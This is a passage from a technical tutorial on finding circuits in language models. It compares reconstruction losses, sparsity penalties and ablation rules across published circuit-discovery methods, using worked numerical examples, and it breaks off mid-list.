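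Published circuits can rank very differently on logit difference and KL divergence. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) compares four methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2. The circuit from DiscoGP, a method that removes individual weights as well as connections, had the largest logit difference, 8.75, but also the worst KL, 6.69 nats. The KL would be about that high if the model were certain of a token and the circuit gave it a probability of about 0.1%. The circuit from Bhaskar and colleagues' edge-pruning method had a logit difference of only 3.62 but a KL of 0.17.

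Haider and colleagues train their circuits on KL plus a margin term, so a circuit has to match the model and also give the right answer a logit lead of at least m. An exact copy of the model satisfies both terms as long as m is no larger than the model's own logit difference. With a larger m the terms conflict, because the circuit has to exceed the model's logit difference to satisfy the margin. They also conflict if the model is wrong and the researcher makes the correct token the target. Haider and colleagues' circuit had a logit difference of 5.01 and a KL of 0.47, both higher than for edge pruning. The margin may be one reason, but the circuit was also much smaller, which by itself tends to raise KL.

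*EXP-CAM* (2025), which looks for the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision, combines KL with cross-entropy on the classifier's predicted label. Both terms push the circuit toward the same top label. Unlike a margin loss, cross-entropy keeps falling as that label's probability rises, so the combination always pushes the circuit to give the label a somewhat higher probability than the model does.

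### The order of the distributions

KL isn't symmetric. Putting the full model's distribution first, as in the formula above, weights each token by the full model's probability for it, so the largest penalties go to circuits that miss tokens to which the full model gives high probability. Reversing the order most heavily penalizes circuits that favor tokens to which the full model gives low probability. In the worked example, the two-class value is 0.320 with the full model first and 0.235 with the circuit first. Conmy and colleagues put the full model first. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order, combining KL with a sparsity penalty to transfer circuits from small models to larger ones.

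Some papers say that they minimize cross-entropy when they are in effect minimizing KL. The two are related by an identity that *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) sets out:

KL = −Σ p(v) log q(v) − entropy of p

The first term is the cross-entropy against the model's whole distribution p, not a single target token. The entropy of p doesn't depend on the masks, so minimizing this cross-entropy leads to the same circuit as minimizing KL. But its lowest possible value is the entropy of p rather than zero, so its value alone doesn't measure how close the circuit is to the model.

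*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) uses this shortcut to learn masks over neurons. However, it writes the KL with the circuit's distribution first, and the shortcut isn't valid in that order because the entropy term is then the circuit's entropy, which changes with the masks. Anyone reimplementing such a method should check which order the code uses.

### Evidence from recovered circuits

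Conmy and colleagues tested how the loss affects the circuit by comparing the edges a search recovers with circuits that other researchers had found by hand for three language tasks. Two of the tasks, indirect object identification and greater-than, appeared in earlier sections. In the third, Docstring, a small four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

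They ran each of three search methods twice, once with KL and once with the metric from the task's original study. That metric was the probability difference for the greater-than task and the logit difference for the other two tasks. ACDC removes an edge if doing so worsens the loss by less than a threshold, head importance scoring ranks components by gradients, and subnetwork probing learns masks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the search perfectly separates the hand-found edges from the rest and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

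| Search method | Docstring: KL | Docstring: task metric | Greater-than: KL | Greater-than: task metric | Indirect object: KL | Indirect object: task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.707 |

For ACDC, switching from the task metric to KL made a large difference on two tasks. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL was the "least flawed" metric they had tried, with Docstring as the exception. The table doesn't support that exception, since ACDC did slightly better with KL there too. The logit difference scored higher on Docstring, about 0.93 to 0.91, only when they replaced removed activity with zeros.

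The individual Docstring circuits don't show which loss is better either. A 34-edge circuit found with KL had a mean logit difference of −1.7, so on average it favored wrong names, while a 98-edge circuit found with the logit difference reached 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the full model. But a 258-edge circuit found with KL reached 0.58 and also had the lowest KL of the three, so circuit size may explain as much of the difference as the choice of loss does.

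Results from the other two search methods weaken the general case for KL, because the task metric did better in five of their six comparisons, though mostly by small margins. The strongest evidence for KL comes from ACDC, which removes edges one after another and can remove the wrong ones if the metric improves as edges disappear. The reference circuits are also imperfect, and Conmy and colleagues suspect that they contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

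Two observations help explain ACDC's trouble with task metrics. First, some of the small circuits for indirect object identification overshot the full model, reaching logit differences above 15 compared with about 4. Second, the circuit found by hand includes "negative name mover heads", which lower the score of the correct name. Removing them increases the logit difference, so ACDC did not recover them at any threshold with that metric. It did recover them with KL, but only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that included many heads outside the hand-found circuit.

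Conmy and colleagues found it unstable to match the model's logit difference instead of maximizing the circuit's. Removing a helpful component lowers the circuit's logit difference. This widens the gap if the circuit is currently below the model, so the algorithm keeps the component, but narrows the gap if the circuit is above the model, so the algorithm removes it. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, and the result depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. This may not be a problem for a method that learns all the masks together, since it doesn't visit edges in sequence.

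*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu et al., 2025) tests what happens without a reconstruction loss. The method adds noise to every component and learns how much each one can tolerate. Its objective combines a KL term, which keeps the noised model's output close to the original's, with an information penalty, which favors more noise. On indirect object identification, dropping the penalty made the method slightly worse at recovering the attention heads that researchers had found by hand, while dropping the KL term made it much worse. This is expected, because without the KL term nothing in the objective depends on the model's output. The experiment shows that the search needs a reconstruction loss, but not that KL is the best one, because Bian et al. didn't try another loss in its place.

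### Numerical errors in KL

KL can become infinite on a computer, even though softmax probabilities are mathematically never zero. If a token's logit is far enough below the others, its probability is so small that it rounds to zero. If this happens to q(v) while p(v) is still positive, the formula divides by zero. Wu and colleagues encountered this with Pythia-160M, a small open model, in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Their main results report only logit and probability differences, but they reached the same conclusions in their runs with KL.

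Computing log q(v) directly from the logits, as z(v) − log Σ exp(z(w)), avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Finished circuits can also be compared using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. Mondorf and colleagues use a version normalized to lie between 0 and 1, because KL has no upper limit and is hard to compare across tasks.

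Very small KL values cause a different problem. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, recalculated the scores that a standard circuit library gives to edges when it ablates them one at a time. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which is impossible for KL, or more than 10% off. In 32-bit arithmetic, 19% of the scores were wrong for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 46% for greater-than in the same model, and 59% for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium.

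These errors arise because the KL between two similar distributions is roughly proportional to the square of their difference, while the standard formula sums much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Rounding errors in those terms can exceed the true result. A common remedy is to set negative scores to zero, but this doesn't correct the positive scores that are wrong.

How much these errors matter depends on the arithmetic precision and the size of the circuit. In 32-bit arithmetic, the errors affected scores below about one millionth of a nat, so a search with a very low threshold could keep or drop the wrong minor edges. The 1,000 highest-scoring edges were correct in every 32-bit setting. In 16-bit arithmetic on GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the top 1,000 edges were correct. A formula that uses the logits and sums only non-negative terms raised this to 99.9% and eliminated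 all the wrong scores in the 32-bit runs.

### Matching the loss to the question

KL fits best when the question is why the model produced this distribution, including how confident it was. Even at a single position, though, it requires the circuit to explain every other token as well. Suppose the model gives "her" 0.586, "the" 0.25 and "a" 0.05, and that one component affects only how probability divides between "the" and "a". Without it, both get 0.15. The probability of "her" hasn't changed, but KL has risen:

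0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.15) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.15) = 0.073 nats

If the sparsity penalty is less than 0.073 per component, the best circuit for "her" will include a component that only affects the choice between two articles. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the circuit could include many such components, and someone reading it couldn't tell them from the ones that matter for "her".

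Merging tokens into classes before computing KL removes this requirement. The two-class KL from the worked example can serve as the loss, and it is zero when the circuit gives "her" the same probability as the model does, however the remaining probability is divided. Using three classes ("her", "his" and everything else) also preserves the contrast between "her" and "his". Another option is to compute KL over "her" and "his" alone, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. This loss is zero when the circuit's logit difference equals the model's, so it doesn't reward overshooting, but it still ignores all other tokens.

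KL is instead too lenient on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If the target's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.002, KL may rise by as little as 0.028 nats, less than half the increase for the change between "the" and "a". Cross-entropy on the target rises by 2.3 nats. A loss that refers directly to the target token is therefore better for explaining why the model gave an unlikely token any probability at all.

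The logit difference suits questions about a specific contrast, such as why "her" scores higher than "his", and works well for measuring the effect of one component at a time. It also has an advantage over KL when a method estimates effects from gradients at the full model. There q equals p for every token, so the slope of KL is zero and a simple gradient estimate gives every component a score of zero. The slope of the logit difference doesn't vanish there. For learning a mask, the two-candidate cross-entropy is safer because its diminishing returns leave less to gain from exceeding the model's value. The probability difference serves the same purpose for groups of answers, but it too can exceed the model's value.

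A low cross-entropy on the target shows only that the circuit's components are enough to make that token likely. That may be all a researcher needs, for example when looking for the parts of the model that can supply the princess's gender. But this loss doesn't depend on what the full model predicts, so a search can try to lower it for any token, even a nonsensical one (see the section on testing). Reporting the target's probability in both the full model and the circuit at least shows whether the circuit makes the target more likely than the full model does.

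## Choosing the sparsity penalty and its strength

A reconstruction loss alone does little to shrink the circuit. KL is already zero for the full model, and dropping a component reduces cross-entropy on the target only if that component lowers the probability of "her", so all the others can stay without raising the loss. The sparsity penalty raises the loss for keeping them, and its form and strength λ determine how much of the model ends up in the circuit.

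### λ as a price

If the penalty is a plain count, each component kept adds λ to the objective, in the same units as the reconstruction loss. Suppose that removing three components would raise KL by 0.40, 0.06 and 0.01 nats respectively, and that these effects add up. At λ = 0.1, the best circuit keeps only the first, because removing either of the others lowers the penalty by more than it raises KL. At λ = 0.05 it keeps the second as well, and it keeps the third only if λ is below 0.01.

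The sparsity penalty λ is easiest to interpret when the loss is cross-entropy on the target. With λ = 0.1, each component must multiply the target's probability by at least exp(0.1), or about 1.105, to stay in the circuit. If a researcher instead averages the loss over all 14 positions of a prompt and leaves λ at 0.1, a component that helps at only one position must lower the loss there by at least 1.4 nats.

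The effects of components often aren't additive. The table shows two ways this can happen with a pair of components, A and B, at λ = 0.1. In one case either component is enough on its own, and in the other both are needed.

| Components kept | Either is enough: loss | Total with penalty | Both needed: loss | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
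| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When either A or B is enough, removing just one of them from the full model does not raise the loss. An algorithm that tested each component separately and then removed every one whose removal raised the loss by less than the per-component penalty would remove both, and the loss would jump to 0.80. To avoid this, it has to remove one and then retest the other. When both are needed, removing either one raises the loss by 0.15, which is more than the penalty for one component, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both. But removing both also raises the loss by only 0.15 and reduces the total penalty by 0.20. A circuit can therefore be suboptimal even if removing any single component would make the objective worse.

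When two components are interchangeable, the penalty doesn't determine which one stays, so the choice can depend on starting values or random noise. Bhaskar and colleagues ran their search with 12 random seeds and got circuits of almost the same size and KL divergence, but any two circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. The researchers suggest that some edges are redundant.

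*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DiscoGP, adds a loss that discourages leaving backups out of the circuit. The loss is lowest when the model without the circuit gives all candidate answers the same probability. With two candidates, the minimum is 0.69 nats. If the circuit contains A but not its backup B, the rest of the model might still give the right answer a probability of 0.9, which would make the loss 1.20 nats. If this loss has a weight of 1, the difference of 0.51 nats is much larger than the sparsity penalty for including B at λ = 0.1.

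### Penalties on the size of the mask

Gradient descent can't minimize a count directly. Lowering a mask from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the count unchanged, and so does every other step until the mask reaches exactly zero, so the slope gives no direction. The simplest substitute is the L1 penalty, which adds up the masks themselves. It belongs to a family of penalties:

penalty = λ × Σ mᵖ, summed over all components

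L1 is the case p = 1, and as p approaches 0, the sum approaches the number of nonzero terms. The table shows the penalty for one component at λ = 1.

| Mask | p = 2 | p = 1 (L1) | p = 0.3 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under an L1 penalty, lowering a mask from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0. A search can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering every mask a little, an effect called shrinkage. Under an Lp penalty with p = 0.3, the first step reduces the penalty by only 0.03 and the second by 0.50, so there is little to gain from weakening a component without removing it. Ten components with masks of 0.1 have the same total penalty as one component with a mask of 1 under L1, but five times as much with p = 0.3.

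A small model shows the consequences. Suppose that removing a component raises the loss by K, and that a partial mask raises it by K(1 − m)², which is roughly how KL behaves close to the full model. At λ = 0.1, the masks with the lowest total loss are:

| K | L1 | p = 0.3 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An L1 penalty shrinks the mask value of an important component and leaves a small nonzero value on a component that contributes too little to justify including it. The researcher then has to round both masks, so the final circuit differs from the one the search optimized.

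With p below 1, though, gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. For the component with K = 0.06 and p = 0.3, the total is 0.100 at a mask of 1, falls to 0.095 at 0.67, then rises again before dropping to 0.060 at zero. Gradient descent starting from 1 would get stuck at 0.67. Braun and colleagues start training with p = 2, because larger values are much easier to optimize, and steadily lower it to 0.4. In the example, lowering p slowly in this way moves the mask to 0.38 at p = 2 and 0.17 at p = 1, and the mask reaches zero before p gets down to 0.9.

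Braun and colleagues penalize the sum of the p-th powers of the causal importances over all subcomponents and positions. They use the same form of penalty to find the subcomponents behind one prediction. They describe its coefficient as one of the most sensitive settings when training a decomposition. If it is too high, reconstruction is poor, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once.

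A further term penalizes subcomponents that are important often. If S is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, the term adds S × log₂(1 + S) to the loss. A subcomponent that is fully important at eight positions adds 25.4, while two subcomponents that are each fully important at four positions add a total of 18.6. The term therefore favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

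### Random masks and the hard-concrete penalty

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, took a different approach to the count, which mathematicians call the L₀ norm. They wanted to remove weights from a network during training. Their method draws each mask at random and charges for the probability that it isn't zero. Each mask has one learned number a, and every training step computes:

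u = a random number between 0 and 1

s = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + a) / β)

m = 1.2 × s − 0.1, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

The last line stretches s slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the ends, so the mask often lands on exactly 0 or 1. This is the "hard-concrete" distribution. With β = 0.5 and a = 0, the mask is 0 in 23% of draws, 1 in another 23%, and somewhere in between in the rest. The penalty is then:

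λ × Σ P(m ≠ 0) = λ × Σ sigmoid(a + β log 11)

For β = 0.5, the probability that a mask is nonzero is 0.96 at a = 2, 0.77 at a = 0 and 0.06 at a = −4. This probability changes smoothly with a, so gradient descent can reduce it. A mask of 0.1 counts as much as a mask of 1, so the penalty doesn't directly reward shrinking a mask that stays above zero. Cao, Sanh and Rush used this method in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) to find small subnetworks within a trained language model. Conmy and colleagues adapted their method, called subnetwork probing, to compare it with ACDC.

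### Step functions with a substitute gradient

A search can also use masks of exactly 0 or 1 at every step. Yu and colleagues draw a score between 0 and 1 for each component and round it before running the model. When they compute the gradient, they act as if they hadn't rounded. Every training step therefore tests a circuit that a researcher could report, and the penalty can be the true share of components kept. But the gradient isn't the real slope of the loss, which is why Louizos and colleagues rejected this approach.

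### Edge Pruning and target sizes

The right λ for a circuit of a given size is hard to guess. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, uses hard-concrete masks but lets the researcher set a target t for the fraction of edges to remove. If s is the fraction removed so far, the penalty is:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. As long as the sparsity s is below its target t, both multipliers grow, which raises the penalty for keeping an edge. In a model with N edges, removing one lowers the penalty by about (λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − s)) / N, so there is still a penalty per edge, but training now determines its size.

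On GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues raise the target sparsity t gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually end slightly below the target, so for very sparse circuits they set t above 1, which would mean removing more than all the edges. Sparsity can never reach that target, so λ₁ keeps rising until training stops, and the circuit's size depends partly on how long training runs.

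Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they also gave each node a mask and multiplied each edge's mask by that of its source node. Changing one node's mask can then remove many edges. After training, they use the average mask value as the share of edges to keep, and search for the rounding threshold that yields that share. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

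On indirect object identification with 200 prompts, the method removed 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for an ACDC circuit of the same size. The search took 46 minutes, while ACDC took more than five hours. A faster method that scores edges by gradients took 21 seconds, but its KL was 3.47.

In CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model, but its answers matched the model's on only 90% of prompts. So a task circuit can come close to the model's average accuracy and still fail to reproduce a particular prediction.

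### An information penalty

The information penalty of Bian and colleagues measures how much of a component's signal gets through the added noise, which has the same mean and spread as the component's activity. For a single component whose activity lies a standard deviations from its mean, the standard formula for Gaussian noise is:

−log(1 − m) + ((1 − m)² + m²a² − 1) / 2

With a = 1, the penalty is 0.015 at a mask of 0.1, 0.44 at 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and infinite at 1. Bian and colleagues pool the components in their version. Unlike a penalty with p below 1, this formula barely penalizes weak signals and lets no component through intact. The masks therefore work best as a ranking, from which the researcher keeps as many top components as they want. In tests on indirect object identification, a larger coefficient gave smaller masks and a higher KL.

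Bian and colleagues also tried replacing parts of their method on the greater-than task. Hard-concrete masks gave a better probability difference than noise only for circuits with fewer than about 45 components. Penalizing the probability of a non-zero mask instead of information gave comparable results below 20 components and clearly worse results above that. They discount the results for small circuits because KL was high for every method at that size. But a person can read 20 components much more easily than 100, so someone explaining one prediction may care most about circuits with fewer than 20 components, where the information penalty had no clear advantage.

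### A complete procedure

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a learned-mask search at OpenAI in enough detail to follow from start to finish. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has few connections. They then looked for circuits for 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. A node in their circuits is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. The search works as follows:

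1. Give each node a parameter between −1 and 1. The node is in the circuit if its parameter is above zero. Starting values are close to 0.1, so the search begins with practically the whole model. One mask covers all prompts and positions.
2. Run the model on 64 pairs of prompts, replacing the activity of removed nodes with its average.
3. Compute the total loss, which is the cross-entropy on the task plus k_coef × k, where k is the number of nodes kept. The coefficient k_coef plays the role of λ and starts at 0.0001, which makes 1,000 nodes cost 0.1 nats.
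4. Update the parameters, using the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step function's slope. At the initial settings it is 0.25 at zero and still 0.20 at the ends of the range, so a node that has left the circuit can return.
5. After training, use bisection to find the number of nodes that gives a loss of exactly 0.15. This number sometimes differs a lot from the one at the end of training.
6. Fit a scale and a shift for the final logits, because circuits with rounded masks are often badly calibrated.
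7. Repeat the search with other settings. An automatic tuning tool runs 32 rounds of eight searches, or 256 in total, for each combination of model and task.

The target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of 0.86 for the right answer. With a target loss, the researcher also doesn't have to choose λ, because the tuning adjusts k_coef along with the learning rate and other settings. The first rounds of tuning usually give poor results and later rounds much better ones, so the size of a circuit depends on the effort spent on the search. A published size is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that would meet the same target.

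Step 6 can determine whether a circuit meets the target loss. If a circuit always gives the right one of two answers a logit lead of 1, its cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.31, which fails. Doubling the logits in step 6 reduces this to 0.13, which passes, without changing the circuit's components. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general. It would be a serious problem for explaining one prediction, because a large enough scale can turn any small lead for the target answer into near certainty.

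Gao and colleagues compared their learned masks with picking the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores, and the learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss. They also tried hard-concrete masks and couldn't improve on their own method, but they give no figures for this comparison. Edge Pruning works well with hard-concrete masks, so this result is weak evidence about which relaxation is better for other models and units.

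The search also leaves some nodes that have almost no effect, and Gao and colleagues removed these by hand in the three circuits they studied closely. The finished circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In a circuit for counting nested brackets, two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to one channel. Removing the later layer weakened the signal, and a mask of 0 or 1 can't strengthen the earlier layer to compensate, so the researchers made both changes by hand.

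In the main size comparison, circuits in a model with mostly zero weights were roughly 16 times smaller at any given loss than circuits in an ordinary dense model that predicts text about equally well. The comparison used the same tasks and search method for both models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

### What to count

The factor of 16 also depends on whether size is counted in nodes or edges. Gao and colleagues' search penalizes nodes, but they mainly measure circuit size by the number of edges, which they define as non-zero weights between nodes. If ten kept channels feed ten kept neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them and a sparse model might have 20. The two circuits would have the same number of nodes, but the dense model's circuit would have five times as many edges.

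Converting circuit sizes from nodes to edges can favor one method over another. To compare subnetwork probing with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two nodes that subnetwork probing's masks had kept. Ten nodes that each read from all the earlier ones have 45 edges between them, even if the prediction depends only on a chain of nine edges. A method that masks nodes can't discard the other 36 edges while keeping all ten nodes, as a method that masks edges can.

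The size of a circuit also depends on whether positions are counted separately. In the language model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, an average of 205 subcomponents are causally important at each position. On a 14-token prompt, this makes about 2,870 pairs of a subcomponent and a position. The number of distinct subcomponents could range from about 205 to 2,870, depending on how many recur. A penalty on pairs increases with every position at which a subcomponent appears, while a penalty on distinct subcomponents counts each one only once.

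Units also differ in how much computation they contain. Braun and colleagues compared their subcomponents with learned features on three measures of size: active units per module, active units per MLP block, and the total number of parameters in the active units. Their method did better on all three, which is stronger evidence than doing better on only one.

Sparsity percentages also cause confusion. The CodeLlama-13B circuit leaves out 99.97% of the model's edges and the GPT-2 small circuit only 96.6%, but the first has 1,041 edges and the second about 1,100, so reading either would take about the same amount of work.

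### Size–loss curves

Even when circuit size is measured in a fixed unit, a single circuit shows the result at only one penalty strength. If one method finds 50 components with a KL of 0.3 and another finds 80 with a KL of 0.2, neither is clearly better. Repeating the search at several sizes and plotting loss against size allows a fair comparison, and the curves may cross. On the greater-than task, the method of Bian and colleagues did about as well as ACDC with more than 70 components and worse with few.

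The shape of the loss curve also helps in choosing a circuit. If the loss drops steeply up to 12 components and hardly changes after that, 12 is a natural place to stop. If it declines evenly, the model probably spreads the computation over many parts, and any cutoff is arbitrary. With KL, the curve reaches zero at the full model. With cross-entropy on the target, it can dip below the full model's loss and rise again, because some of the components added later lower the target's probability.

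Varying λ may not reveal the whole curve of loss against circuit size. Suppose the best circuits with 10, 20 and 30 components have losses of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The 20-component circuit beats the smaller one only if λ is below 0.01, and beats the larger one only if λ is above 0.03, so no value of λ selects it. A search with a target size or a target loss can still find it. For one prediction, a curve may need only a few short runs, since Braun and colleagues report that their single-prompt search typically converges within a few hundred steps. But each point on the curve comes from a separate search, so the 10-component circuit isn't necessarily part of the 20-component one.

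## Deciding what happens to the removed components

Every loss on a size–loss curve also depends on what replaces the activity of the removed components. Later components still take those activities as input, so the search has to supply some value for them. Changing that value can change the best circuit even if the loss function and the sparsity penalty stay the same.

Suppose three components raise the logit of "her" above that of "the" after "The princess lost". One carries gender information, one responds to the verb, and one adds the same amount on any text. The first three rows give their contributions to the logit difference, and the last three give the drop each removal causes.

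| | Gender | Verb | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| "The prince lost" | −2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Drop with zero ablation | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Drop with mean ablation | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Drop with counterfactual ablation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the loss is the drop in the logit difference and each component in the circuit adds a penalty of 1, the best circuit has all three components under zero ablation, two under mean ablation, and only the gender component under counterfactual ablation.

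### Replacement values in use

| Replacement | What stays in place | What it can hide or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing of the component's output | A constant output looks important although it carries no information about the prompt |
| Mean over a set of texts | The average output | A component that is near its average on this prompt looks unnecessary |
| Activity on a counterfactual prompt | Everything that depends only on what the two prompts share | The parts that process the shared facts drop out |
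| Activity on a randomly drawn prompt (resampling) | Whatever all the prompts in the pool share | A component can look important because the replacement misleads the model |
| Optimized constant | A fixed value that keeps the loss low | The constant may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use |

For mean ablation, the choice of texts to average over also matters. Gao and colleagues use the model's training data. If a researcher averages over "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" instead, the verb component's mean is 3, and removing it changes nothing. Averaging over a single text removes nothing. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), point out that this can happen by accident at the last position in a dataset, because only the longest prompt reaches it and the mean there is that prompt's own activity. They avoid the problem by pooling the late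 positions.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can raise the loss. One is deletion, where the model loses information it needs. The other is spoofing, where the replacement adds information that is false or conflicts with what the other components carry. Spoofing can put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would assign each label a probability of 0.5, giving a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the component's activity is replaced with its activity on the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component is equally important in both cases, so the additional loss comes entirely from the replacement.

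Optimized constants are meant to reduce spoofing. For each removed component, Li and Janson look for the constant that gives the lowest average KL divergence from the full model over a task's prompts. They start from the mean and use gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because zero and the mean are constants and resampling picks constants at random.

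The next table compares the rules on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The first two columns of numbers give the KL as a multiple of its value with optimized constants. The first is for removing the median attention head or MLP block, and the second is for the best 1,000-edge circuit found under each rule. The last column shows how well each rule's ranking of single components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

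| Replacement | One component removed | All but 1,000 edges removed | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | not tested | 0.59 |
| Resampling | 5.6 | 8.3 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Optimized constant | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |

Li and Janson attribute the excess loss under zero, mean and resample ablation to spoofing. If they are right, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from the inserted zero. The choice of ablation rule also affects how well the circuit of Wang and colleagues compares with alternatives. With optimized constants, the best circuit of the same size has a loss only 29% lower than theirs. Under the other rules tested on circuits, searches found circuits with fewer edges and losses 84% to 85% lower.

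But a constant tuned to keep the loss low may also lower the loss of a circuit that leaves out something important. Li and Janson acknowledge that their constants could bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small give some reason to doubt this, since they take over much of the copying when the primary heads are missing.

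To explain a single prediction, the researcher also has to fit the constants on other prompts. If "The princess lost" is the only prompt, the best constant for each component is its original activity. The KL is then zero even with every component "removed", so an empty circuit gets a perfect score.

### Facts that both prompts share

Counterfactual ablation comes closest to optimized constants in the table, but it can miss whole steps of a computation. For example, in one Python task that Gao and colleagues study, the code creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model has to follow a later mention of the variable with ".add" or "+=". Their sparse model does this in two steps. One attention head copies the variable's name, such as "current", to the place where the code creates the set. At the end of the prompt, another head uses that name to find this place and copies the variable's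 type from it.

The two prompts in each pair have different types but the same variable name. Replacing the copied name with the one from the other prompt therefore changes nothing, and the search leaves out the part that copies it. An average over Python code doesn't identify any particular variable, so mean ablation removes the name and the circuit has to include the copying step. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching in activity from the paired prompt made good scores much easier to reach but gave unsatisfying circuits.

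In the princess example, the counterfactual "The prince lost" leaves out the verb component for the same reason. This omission is fine if the question is why the model prefers "her" to "his", so the counterfactual prompt narrows the question much as a contrast token does. Finding the verb component requires a second counterfactual with a different verb. Counterfactual prompts also need to align token by token with the original, and Li and Janson note that a suitable one may not exist for some behaviors.

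Gao and colleagues considered resampling, which they take from causal scrubbing and which requires that an irrelevant component be able to take its activity from any other text without affecting the result. They found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so they used the mean. An average can put the model in an unusual state, but they argue that such states should hurt performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. This is plausible for a removal chosen at random, but a search compares a very large number of removals and keeps the ones that help, so it may select the rare exceptions.

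### Removals that cancel

The search can exploit errors that cancel. Suppose that a model's output is the sum of four components:

A + B + C + D = 1 + 5 − 3 − 2 = 1

Removing B, C or D alone changes the output by 5, 3 or 2. Removing all three leaves the output at 1, because their contributions add up to zero. A search that sets removed components to zero will therefore keep only A, which has the smallest effect of the four. Such cancellation is more likely in larger models. Even 20 components have about a million subsets, so there is a good chance that the contributions in at least one subset nearly cancel.

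A circuit consisting only of A implies that B doesn't matter, but the full model's output falls to −4 without B. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire therefore count components as important if they can be removed together but not separately. One could instead call B, C and D irrelevant here, since they have no joint effect.

### Partial removal

The remedy is to test the circuit with the other components partly present. Bushnaq and colleagues learn a causal importance g for each subcomponent and compute its mask as

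m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always has a mask of 1. With g = 0 the mask equals r, so the subcomponent can be absent, fully present or anything in between, and with g = 0.4 the mask can range from 0.4 to 1. The mask multiplies a piece of a weight matrix, so there is no need to choose replacement activity, although a mask of 0 still sets that piece's contribution to zero.

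What the circuit has to achieve depends on r:

- If r is always zero, the mask is simply g, as in most methods that learn masks. The circuit only has to work when everything else is absent at once.
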